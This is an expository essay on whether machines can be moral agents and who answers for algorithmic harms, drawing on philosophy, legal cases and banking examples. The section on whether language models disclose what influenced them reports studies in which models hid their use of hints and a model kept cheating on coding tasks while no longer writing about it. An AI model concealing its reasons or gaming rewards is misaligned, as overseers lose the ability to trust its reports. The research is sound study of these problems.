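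This approach has the odd consequence that a bank's software could stop being an agent for a customer once the bank published its code, even though its decisions would stay exactly the same. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency depends on the level of abstraction, and they consider the closed view appropriate for software whose users can't see the code. This makes "agent" a convenient description for users, but a poor basis for deciding who should answer for a refusal. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to argue against them. At the designer's level, there are differences between people and computers that a user can't see, and the designer remains responsible even for a program that can change its own programming.

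Floridi and Sanders count any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one human and one artificial. One kills a patient and the other cures her. An observer who can see only how interactive, autonomous and adaptive they are can't tell which is the human. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if one is a moral agent, so is the other. Their critics would say that the observer can't tell them apart because those three properties leave out what matters, such as whether either agent knew what death was.

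### Working out a moral threshold

Floridi and Sanders define a good agent with a threshold function, a formula that turns the observables into a single number. People set a tolerance, the highest acceptable value for that number. The agent is morally good if the number never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if it ever does.

Suppose a hospital wants its insulin systems to keep each patient's blood sugar between 100 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The threshold function is the distance outside that range, and the tolerance is 45. A reading of 220 is acceptable because it is 40 above the range, but a reading of 230 is not, because it is 50 above. The table shows one night's readings for two patients, each with a different system.

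| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 150 | 190 |
| 2 a.m. | 110 | 215 |
| 3 a.m. | 60 | 220 |
| 4 a.m. | 95 | 205 |
| 5 a.m. | 130 | 185 |
| Highest value if low and high readings count equally | 40: good | 40: good |
| Highest value if low readings count three times as much | 120: evil | 40: good |

If low and high readings count equally, both systems are good. But a blood sugar of 60 is dangerously low for someone on insulin, who could become confused or lose consciousness if it fell further, while one night at 220 usually does much less harm. A doctor might therefore give each point below the range triple weight. System A's 3 a.m. reading then scores 3 × 40 = 120, which makes the system evil even though its behavior hasn't changed.

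Floridi and Sanders say that people use ethical judgement to set the tolerance. The example shows that people also need it to choose the formula. Once they have made those choices, a computer can check the result without understanding anything about illness.

The definition is also very strict, because one bad reading in ten years makes a system evil. Floridi and Sanders suggest a more realistic function for an email filter, the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. A hospital could similarly limit the percentage of dangerous readings, but the system could then count as good even if one of those readings killed a patient. Someone would have to decide how to combine the number of errors with their severity, much as the bank had to decide how to weigh a borrower's losses against its own.

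### Whether this leaves evaluation out of morality

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action. It is responsible only if it also had the right mental states, such as an intention. System A would be accountable for the reading of 60 but not responsible for it.

"Accountable" here means little more than that the system caused the harm and that the harm matters morally. This is a much weaker notion of accountability than having to explain and justify one's conduct to others. Nobody expects System A to explain or defend the dose, so a hospital manager who told a patient's family that the system was accountable would be badly misleading them.

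Floridi and Sanders consider the objection that moral agency without responsibility is empty. When we call someone a moral agent, we normally mean that we can praise or blame them for their conduct, and it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. According to the objection, without praise or blame we are left only with causes.

They answer that moral evaluation involves more than assigning responsibility. Parents tell children that an action was wrong before the children are old enough to be responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog does something good when it finds a missing person, even though it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but he did both. His story is tragic because he was the source of evil without being responsible for it.

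Since blame makes no sense for machines, Floridi and Sanders propose modifying a harmful one, isolating it from other systems or deleting it, much as antivirus software already does with infected files. They also hope to end the search for a guilty individual when many teams and bought-in components contributed to a program.

Floridi and Sanders's answer shows that people can evaluate actions without blaming anyone, but we can also call a bridge dangerous, repair it and close it to traffic without calling it an agent. Their examples of children and dogs are more persuasive because both have wants and can learn what people expect of them. A small child is also on the way to becoming responsible, which is partly why parents explain things. The insulin system is more like the bridge. Johnson objects that a debate about moral agency should not use a level of abstraction that separates a machine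 from the people who design and use it. She seems right when the question is who should be held accountable. If the hospital only wants to find out which system is causing dangerous readings, the level that Floridi and Sanders chose may be adequate.

### Machines that appear to be agents

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, agrees with Floridi and Sanders that philosophers should stop looking for mental states inside machines, but wants to keep the ordinary link between agency and responsibility. He points out that we can't inspect other people's minds either. A court can't observe a defendant's free will at the moment of the crime, so it reconstructs what happened and judges by how the defendant appears. Coeckelbergh therefore proposes that we can treat a machine as "virtually" responsible to the extent that it appears to be a moral agent. Any blame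 or punishment would also be virtual.

He didn't think any robot of the time appeared to be a moral agent, and he doubted that anyone would soon build one that did. Until then, he wanted people to blame users and designers unless they could show that they were not responsible. Language models have since made it much easier to build a machine that appears to be a moral agent. A bank's chatbot can sound regretful as it apologises to the carer, gives reasons for the refusal and promises to do better.

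A weakness in Coeckelbergh's proposal is that it treats the appearance of remorse as sufficient in itself. A court treats a defendant's tears as *evidence* of remorse and would ignore them if it learned that he had rehearsed them. A company can design the appearance of remorse, so a chatbot that apologises well could calm angry customers while the people who set the lending policy change nothing. Coeckelbergh himself worries that virtual punishment would help to dehumanise society.

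The philosopher David Gunkel also moves the question away from what a machine has inside it. He helped to organise *The Machine Question*, a 2012 symposium on whether a machine could be a moral agent or a moral patient. Gunkel thinks that in practice people respond to others before they know much about them, whereas philosophers usually try to establish what a thing is, for example whether it can feel, before deciding how to treat it. On this view, moral status comes from relations, so a family gives its dog a status by naming it and giving it a place by the fire, whatever the family believes about canine consciousness.

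Gunkel's account describes fairly well how people come to care about pets and robots, but it does not easily explain what we owe people with whom nobody has a relationship. A shopkeeper may never meet anyone at her bank, and a lonely patient may have no visitors, but their claims to fair treatment are as strong as anyone else's. The account also gives companies a reason to sell machines that are easy to love.

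Brey (2014) takes a more modest middle position, calling machines "moral factors" because they influence moral outcomes but don't meet the usual definition of a moral agent. The term fits both the landmine and the lending program, and it lets us say that a machine made things worse without suggesting that it was at fault.

### Decisions to keep for people

Even if engineers one day built a real moral agent, we might not want it to make every decision. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that developers have built machines that pick out what matters in a situation and act for moral reasons, but have no conscious experience. She argues against what she calls Indifference, the view that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker.

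Semler argues that some decisions require more than moral agency. Unlike people, the machines she imagines are not moral patients and have at most states that work like emotions. She thinks these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships or certain forms of responsibility. The opposing view, that we should be indifferent to whether a human or a machine decides, has some initial appeal because it shouldn't matter which of two equally competent human doctors makes a decision. Preferring a human doctor to an equally competent machine might then look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

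A doctor and a machine might both advise a family to stop treating a dying man, for the same reasons. The family may still want the advice to come from someone who can grieve with them and would feel remorse if it were wrong, though they wouldn't need this from whoever schedules appointments.

Semler thinks it would sometimes be impermissible to let a machine decide, though she doesn't claim that people make better decisions. Calling it impermissible is a stronger claim than saying we have some reason to prefer a person. If the machine gave fewer families bad advice, a hospital would have to weigh the avoided mistakes against the value of having a person there. The hospital could also let the machine advise and leave the decision to a doctor.

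### Legal persons

A legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights or duties in its own name, for example by owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. Legal personhood is different from moral status. A newborn can inherit a house but can't act for moral reasons. People can wrong a dog, though in most places it can't sue them. Companies are legal persons whether or not they are moral agents.

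In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, creating a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also mentioned compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament mainly wanted to make sure that victims received money, and it did not claim that robots had feelings.

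In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, that giving robots the legal status of a natural person would imply human rights for them, and that the legal status of a company assumes there are people directing it. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal. In 2020 the Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

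The practical objection to treating a machine as a legal person is that the people it harms may recover less of their losses. Suppose an insulin system causes $2 million of harm, and the law treats it as a person with its own fund of $200,000. If only the system is liable, the patient's family recovers 10% of the loss. If the hospital or the manufacturer is liable, the family can probably recover much more, and whichever is liable has a financial reason to fix the system. A larger fund would help the family, but the money would still have to come from the people who make, own or use the system.

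In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an airline made a similar attempt to separate itself from its software. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

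The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages (Mondaq, *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*).

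The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it, and Air Canada never explained its argument properly. But Rivers could decide the case without finding out whether the chatbot understood bereavement. Calling the chatbot an agent probably wouldn't have helped the airline, since companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work.

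Some American states have ruled out legal personality for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Idaho law lists AI with environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Animals can suffer and stones can't, so the list isn't based on moral status. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient, but sentience is a factual question that a legislature can't settle by vote.

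In 2025 Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that lawmakers stop treating personhood as all or nothing. They describe it as a bundle of rights and duties that societies give to entities for practical reasons, and think lawmakers could divide the bundle. For example, a law could require an AI agent that makes contracts to keep money in an account that a court could seize, without giving the agent a right to vote or to stay switched on. Maritime law already does something similar by letting a claimant sue a ship and have it seized.

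The proposal makes most sense for an agent whose owner nobody can find. It adds little when a known bank or hospital runs the system, and it could do harm if the agent's account limited what its owner had to pay. Lawmakers could prevent this by having the account supplement the owner's liability rather than replace it.

### What follows from calling a machine an object

If a moral agent must act for moral reasons, a machine that can't recognise moral reasons as reasons isn't a moral agent. In that sense, its lack of moral understanding makes it an object. But we could still wrong it if it could suffer, just as we can wrong a newborn, who also lacks moral understanding. The case against treating today's lending systems as moral patients is that there is little reason to think they feel anything, whether or not they understand fairness.

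A machine that lacks understanding isn't necessarily morally neutral, as the example of the landmine shows. Its lack of understanding doesn't settle its legal status either, since lawmakers can give legal duties to things that understand nothing.

A machine can be an object and still be designed ethically. MedEthEx and a lending program whose cutoff takes account of the borrower's losses are both objects in Johnson's sense, because neither forms an intention to act. Someone who holds the object view can therefore support much of the practical work in machine ethics and reject only descriptions of the resulting machine as a colleague with duties of its own.

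## What accountability requires and which parts a machine can supply

Even if a program is only an object, it can be important when a customer asks her bank to account for a decision. The bank needs the program's records to find out what happened, and it might use a language model to draft its reply. Whether this makes the program itself accountable depends on what accountability requires.

### An actor and a forum

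Accountability requires two parties, one that has to explain its conduct and one that judges the explanation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) calls them the actor and the forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a court or a journalist.

Suppose the shopkeeper takes her refusal to an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints. The bank has to send him her file and defend its decision. He asks why the cutoff is 10%, decides that the bank ignored evidence about her sales and recommends that it reconsider her application. If the bank had only published its lending policy, it would have been transparent, but no specific person or body would have examined how it treated her. If it had asked customers to comment on the policy beforehand, they would have helped shape it, but the bank wouldn't have had to justify anything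 afterwards.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but can still get a wrong corrected, and bad publicity alone can end a career.

People also use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that advertises "accountable AI" probably means the virtue. Its product may be well documented and easy to inspect even if nobody has to answer for what it does. Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for whatever it brings about, which doesn't require a forum either.

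### What the actor has to be like

Bovens was writing about officials and public agencies, so he had no need to ask what kind of being can be an actor. The philosopher Gary Watson took up a related question in 1996. He argued that we can hold someone responsible in two ways, by treating her action as a sign of what she values or by making demands on her and blaming her if she ignores them. David Shoemaker later divided responsibility into three:

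- Attributability: the action expresses the person's character, so we can admire or despise her for it.
- Answerability: the action reflects her judgement about reasons, so we can ask why she did this instead of that.
- Accountability: the action shows how much regard she has for other people, so anger or gratitude makes sense.

Shoemaker's "accountability" is much narrower than Bovens's and closer to what most people call blameworthiness. A person can be responsible in one of Shoemaker's three senses but not in another. For example, a man with psychopathy may have a cruel character, but Shoemaker doubts that he is an appropriate target for anger if he can't see why other people's interests should matter to him.

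The table combines Bovens's arrangement with the capacities that Watson and Shoemaker describe.

| Part of accountability | Loan model | Language-model agent | Employee | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses its own values | No, the bank chose its objective | Fairly stable tendencies, which came from training | Yes | Yes, through its policies and votes |
| A record of what happened | Inputs and score, if the bank keeps them | A log of each step, if the bank keeps it | Memory and notes | Files and witnesses |
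| Its actual reasons, and a defence of them | No | Fluent reasons, which may not be the actual ones | Usually | Yes, through its staff |
| Revising its conduct after criticism | Only if someone changes it | Within a conversation, perhaps not afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Consequences that matter to it | No | Probably not | Yes | Only through the people in it |
| Money for compensation | No | Only its owner's | Some | Usually |

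The loan model can supply only a record. The language-model agent is harder to classify because its output appears to fill almost every row, and its explanations look the most convincing.

### Causes and justifications

In an invented example, a simple model starts every applicant at a default risk of 8%. It adds 6 points for the shopkeeper's two overdrafts and 3 for her irregular sales, and subtracts 2 because she owns her van, for a total of 15%. The breakdown is accurate and complete, and anyone can check it. She can also learn from it that without the overdrafts she would have scored 9% and got the loan.

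But she may want to know why the overdrafts should count against her when they happened because a supplier charged her twice by mistake, or why 15% is too high. The cutoff is 10% because someone at the bank decided to count only the bank's own profit. Explaining the model in more detail won't justify that decision, because it was made outside the model. To account for the refusal, the bank has to defend the decision or change it.

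Answerability requires someone's actual reasons, so an explanation can also fail by giving a good reason that wasn't the real one. Suppose a loan officer turns a man down because she dislikes his accent, then searches his file and finds that he has little savings. That might have justified a refusal, but she would be lying if she gave it as her reason, and the ombudsman would learn nothing about how she will treat the next person with that accent.

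A manager can usually find out an employee's reasons by talking to him. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he doesn't. An AI agent may answer the same question well, but nothing guarantees that the conversation will change how it acts the next day.

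### Whether language models disclose what influenced them

Many recent language models write out a series of steps before they answer. In 2025, several teams tested whether these steps give the model's reasons for its answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint came with a message implying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

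In another experiment, models were rewarded for following a hint to a wrong answer. They learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Ordinary training on harder problems made models disclose their use of hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

Results depend on the hint and the model. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that hadn't been trained to reason in steps. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. GPT-4o mini answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments for each answer in 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for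 Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

These models did not disclose an influence without being asked. In January 2026 William Walden reported that reasoning models often did worse, denying that they had relied on a hint even when he allowed them to use it and asked them about unusual content in the prompt.

These figures warrant caution because the hints were artificial, newer models have replaced most of those tested, and a model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was so hard that they had to write out their steps. The written steps are therefore more useful for catching an agent during a complicated fraud than for finding a small bias in a loan decision.

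Suppose a bank's agent decides 10,000 applications, and the applicant's postcode changes the decision in 200 of them. If the agent's written reasoning includes the postcode in 25% of those cases, an auditor who reads it will find 50 and miss 150. She would do better to rerun each application with a different postcode and see which decisions change, because that test doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

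The bank also cannot simply penalise the agent for writing down bad reasons. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

People aren't reliable about their own reasons either. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they hadn't made. So a model doesn't fail at answerability just because its explanations are sometimes wrong. But an employee who gives a reason usually takes on a commitment. If a loan officer tells an ombudsman that she refused a shopkeeper because of overdrafts, her manager can ask why she lent to someone else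 with three overdrafts, and she has to revise her reason or change how she lends. A model's explanation may have no effect on its next decision unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions.

### What punishing a machine could achieve

When engineers say they punish a program during training, they usually mean that they give it a low number after a bad action, and the training procedure then makes similar actions less likely. Suppose a program that makes one decision at a time gets −10 for an unfair refusal and +10 for a fair decision. If the engineers changed these numbers to 90 and 110, the fair decision would still score 20 more and the program could learn the same behaviour, so the negative number is not evidence that the program feels pain.

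Punishing a being that feels and values nothing seems empty. A bank can delete its lending program, but the program has no plans to spoil and no reputation to lose. In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that it makes no sense to hold a machine responsible if nobody can punish it.

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher John Danaher described a problem he called the retribution gap. People tend to want whoever commits a serious wrong to suffer for it. If a robot causes the harm, they will still want someone to be punished, but the robot isn't a suitable target and its makers may not deserve punishment. Danaher worried that people might then look for a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

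Tigard (2021) argues in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* that we can hold machines responsible in some ways. Holding people responsible partly involves objecting to their behaviour and trying to change it, and we can do something similar with a machine that learns. Tigard admits that this falls well short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. He also thinks sanctions would be less likely to work on a machine more intelligent than we are.

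His proposal serves some of the purposes of punishment. Retraining a lending program can stop it from repeating an unfair refusal, and withdrawing it protects other applicants until that is done. If the bank announces the withdrawal, the shopkeeper may feel that someone has recognised the wrong done to her. But that recognition comes from the bank, and any deterrent effect is on other banks, because their programs can't learn from the case. A mechanic who repairs faulty brakes also prevents future harm, but we don't say that he has held the brakes responsible. Tigard's wider use of the phrase is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the bank is no longer accountable.

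### Companies, which have no feelings of their own

Courts fine companies even though, as Tigard notes, a company can't respond to punishment as a person does. The philosopher Christian List doubts that companies have experiences, but he and Philip Pettit have argued that some groups are agents in their own right and can be responsible for what they do. If a company can be responsible without feelings, perhaps a machine can too. List explored the parallel in a 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence.

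The argument that groups have judgements of their own relies on cases like this one. Three members of a bank's credit committee consider a loan. The bank lends only if the applicant can afford the repayments, offers enough security and has a sound business plan.

| | Affordable? | Enough security? | Sound plan? | Would lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
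| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A loan committee that votes on each requirement separately can approve a loan that every member would have refused. The approval is the committee's judgement, since no member shares it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) mentions that such cases make it hard to hold any individual responsible for the group's choice.

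*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) summarises Pettit's three conditions for responsibility. The agent must face choices that can do good or harm, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and have enough control to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, without itself feeling anything about the harm. For example, a chemical firm deciding whether to dump waste in a river can have a policy that defines harm, a committee that compares the options and a budget for the safer one.

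A fine can also deter an agent that has no feelings. If an unfair practice earns a bank $1 million and a regulator has a 20% chance of catching it, a fine above $5 million makes the practice unprofitable on average. Engineers could subtract expected fines from a program's objective, and the program would then avoid the practice too.

However, the comparison fails because a company has its own money to compensate the people it harms, and it contains people who care about the result. A director who is ashamed of the unfair practice can argue for ending it even if the fine is small, and can argue that the company should change its aims. The program would resume the practice as soon as the expected fine fell below the profit, and it contains no one who could object. A company is therefore poor evidence that an agent can be accountable when no part of it has feelings.

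### A character that someone else installed

The arguments so far against holding machines responsible depend on what machines lack. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs, including consciousness and emotion. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because its capacities came from engineers.

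The argument uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly has her brainwashed to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now enjoys working all day, and if she reflects on her new values, she approves of them. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though their minds are alike in every relevant way.

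Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot resembles Beth. Even a robot that learns needs an initial goal, such as a reward function (the formula that scores its actions during training), or it would have no motivation to learn. Its engineers choose that goal, and the robot can't get rid of it. Whatever it does because of the goal therefore traces back to something other people installed.

Genes and parents shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist. Although he didn't choose his upbringing, he could reject its values.

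This answer seems to make responsibility depend on whether an agent can revise its values rather than on where they came from. If a machine could give up its original goals after thinking about them, it would resemble the mercenary more than Beth. People may also have some goals they can't give up, such as avoiding agony, and we don't excuse them for that. The argument works well against a lending program with a fixed objective, but it doesn't rule out every possible machine. Courtenage, who also compares design to hidden manipulation, allows that engineers might one day design a machine so loosely that it could be responsible.

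Companies have designers too, but Courtenage makes an exception for companies because they act through people who can choose freely. Hakli and Mäkelä don't make this exception. They think a group's members control its aims, so responsibility ultimately lies with the members. In a later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they also reject the idea that a machine could bear part of the responsibility in a team of people and machines. If a machine can't be a moral agent, they argue, it can't be partly responsible either. On this view, a bank can't reduce its blame by assigning 30% to the software.

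### The responsibility gap

If a machine can't be responsible, people have to be, but they may have too little control over a learning machine to deserve blame. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thought that society would have to stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* points out that sharing the responsibility among many people doesn't obviously help, because the group may lack knowledge and control just as each member does.

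In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that there are really four gaps. All four could occur when the man with diabetes and a weak heart misses the nurse's calls and ends up in an emergency ward:

- A culpability gap: he has suffered a harm that seems to call for blame, but nobody at the clinic or the software company was careless enough to deserve it.
- A moral accountability gap: his doctor relied on the ranking and can't explain, even to herself, why he fell below the cutoff.
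- A public accountability gap: a public health authority bought the program, and citizens can't get an explanation of how it chooses patients.
- An active responsibility gap: nobody thought it was their job to check whether the ranking missed people like him.

The list is useful because the gaps need different remedies. Compensation doesn't help a doctor explain the ranking, and explaining the ranking more clearly doesn't make anyone responsible for checking it.

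Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour an approach called meaningful human control. As Baum and colleagues explain, it has two conditions. The system's behaviour must track people's reasons, changing if their reasons change, and at least one person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take responsibility for it. The clinic's program might fail the first condition if the staff want to help the sickest patients but the program would rank people in the same order whatever the staff wanted. It would fail the second if only the seller understood it.

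### Doubts about the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new cases, partly by using the kinds of responsibility that Shoemaker describes. A 2025 chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, also concludes that autonomous AI doesn't create a gap.

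In 2022, the philosopher Peter Königs asked when exactly these gaps occur and why they would be bad. Patients sometimes die from a drug's rare side effects although everyone acted properly, and we usually call that bad luck rather than look for someone to blame. The same may be true of the man at the clinic. If the staff tested the ranking properly and had good reason to use it, perhaps nobody deserves blame because nobody did wrong. If they didn't test it, there is no gap, because they were negligent and can be blamed for it.

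This makes the culpability gap look much smaller, but it does not affect the other gaps. A patient who was merely unlucky is still entitled to an explanation, and someone still has to find out whether the same thing is happening to other patients.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or harms somebody, and a machine could take over part of the heavy burden of making them. A surgeon who has to choose which patient gets a kidney might be glad of this. But the patient who doesn't get it still needs someone to ask about the rule, so it would be safer for the hospital to keep its duty to explain, even if the surgeon is relieved of guilt.

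### Answering without being at fault

Another response is to separate responsibility from fault. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harms that come from many actions, each morally neutral. His method is to find everyone who contributed, treat each as fully responsible by default, change what they do, and repeat until the outcome is acceptable. Anyone who can show they weren't involved is excluded. He borrows the idea from strict liability, legal liability that doesn't depend on fault.

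Two Dutch court cases illustrate how this could work. In 1948 the Supreme Court held three cyclists all responsible for riding side by side when traffic rules allowed only two, since any of them could easily have dropped back. In 1931, when a fourth boat moored beside three others on a river where three was the limit, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others couldn't easily have moved.

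The five banks that use the same scoring model are in a similar position. Each may reasonably refuse the shopkeeper a loan, but together their refusals close her shop. On Floridi's approach, all five banks and the company that sells the model would have to answer for the result. If the company could easily vary the model and the banks couldn't, the case would look more like that of the boats, and most of the responsibility would fall on the company.

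Floridi accepts that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they didn't intend. He replies that some unfairness is unavoidable, and that people who know the rule in advance can take care to avoid the harm. He also admits that the rule could make careful people too cautious while reckless people rely on that caution. His reply about fairness is more convincing if responsibility means having to explain and repair a harm than if it means deserving blame. It is reasonable to ask a bank to fix a harm it couldn't have foreseen, but it would be odd to be angry with the bank.

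Baum and colleagues propose what they call strict moral answerability for AI agents. Under this principle, a person who deploys an agent owes an explanation if it does harm, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles her letters and appointments, taking dozens of actions an hour. She can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having it. But she can decide beforehand what it must never disclose and when it must ask her, and afterwards she can read its records and adjust the rules. If it sends unpublished results to a journalist, it is fair to ask her what rules she gave it.

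Jiang and Naumov use an example to show why responsibility often reaches back to an earlier decision. Two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant beside a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. By their definition, a person or firm is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived, whatever the others did. Factory A decides first. If it dumps its waste, B can't save the fish. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because B might still have dumped its own waste. Neither factory is therefore responsible for the deaths.

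Most people would blame A anyway, so the definition looks too strict. But Jiang and Naumov add that A is responsible for the gap itself. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. In their everyday example, a conference paper goes unreviewed. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one. Otherwise nobody is responsible for the missing review, and the chair is responsible for that gap. A clinic manager who introduces a ranking program without giving anyone the job of checking it is like the chair who assigned no reviewer. She may have to answer for the missing check even if she isn't to blame for the patient's emergency.

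### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Giving someone the job of checking can create a different injustice. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complicated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the confusing information from their instruments.

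In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had some control, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

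A bank could easily do the same to a loan officer. Suppose it asks her to approve 200 of the program's refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. She has to write a page of reasons whenever she overrules the program, and nothing when she agrees with it. Her signature on the shopkeeper's letter gives the ombudsman someone to question. But she didn't set the 10% cutoff and can't change it, so he needs to question the people who set it.

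## Who answers for algorithms in banking

When a bank's program harms someone, regulators and courts must work out whom to question and what they can demand. The best-documented case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost more than $460 million in one morning in 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The main account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets.

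Knight's program split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. The trouble built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anything had switched it on, it would not have known when to stop.
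3. In July 2012 Knight wrote code for a new service on the New York Stock Exchange and gave it the switch that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work.

On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read emails of that type. After the opening, the eighth server sent orders without stopping, and Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes to fill 212 customer orders. Its engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

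The SEC sanctioned Knight for the controls it lacked. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block an order. Knight also had no written rule requiring a second person to check new code, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. It agreed to pay $12 million, accept a formal censure and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on exchanges.

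This result didn't require anyone to call the program a wrongdoer. A notion of right and wrong wouldn't have helped the program either. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, so a simple comparison of two totals could have stopped the trading.

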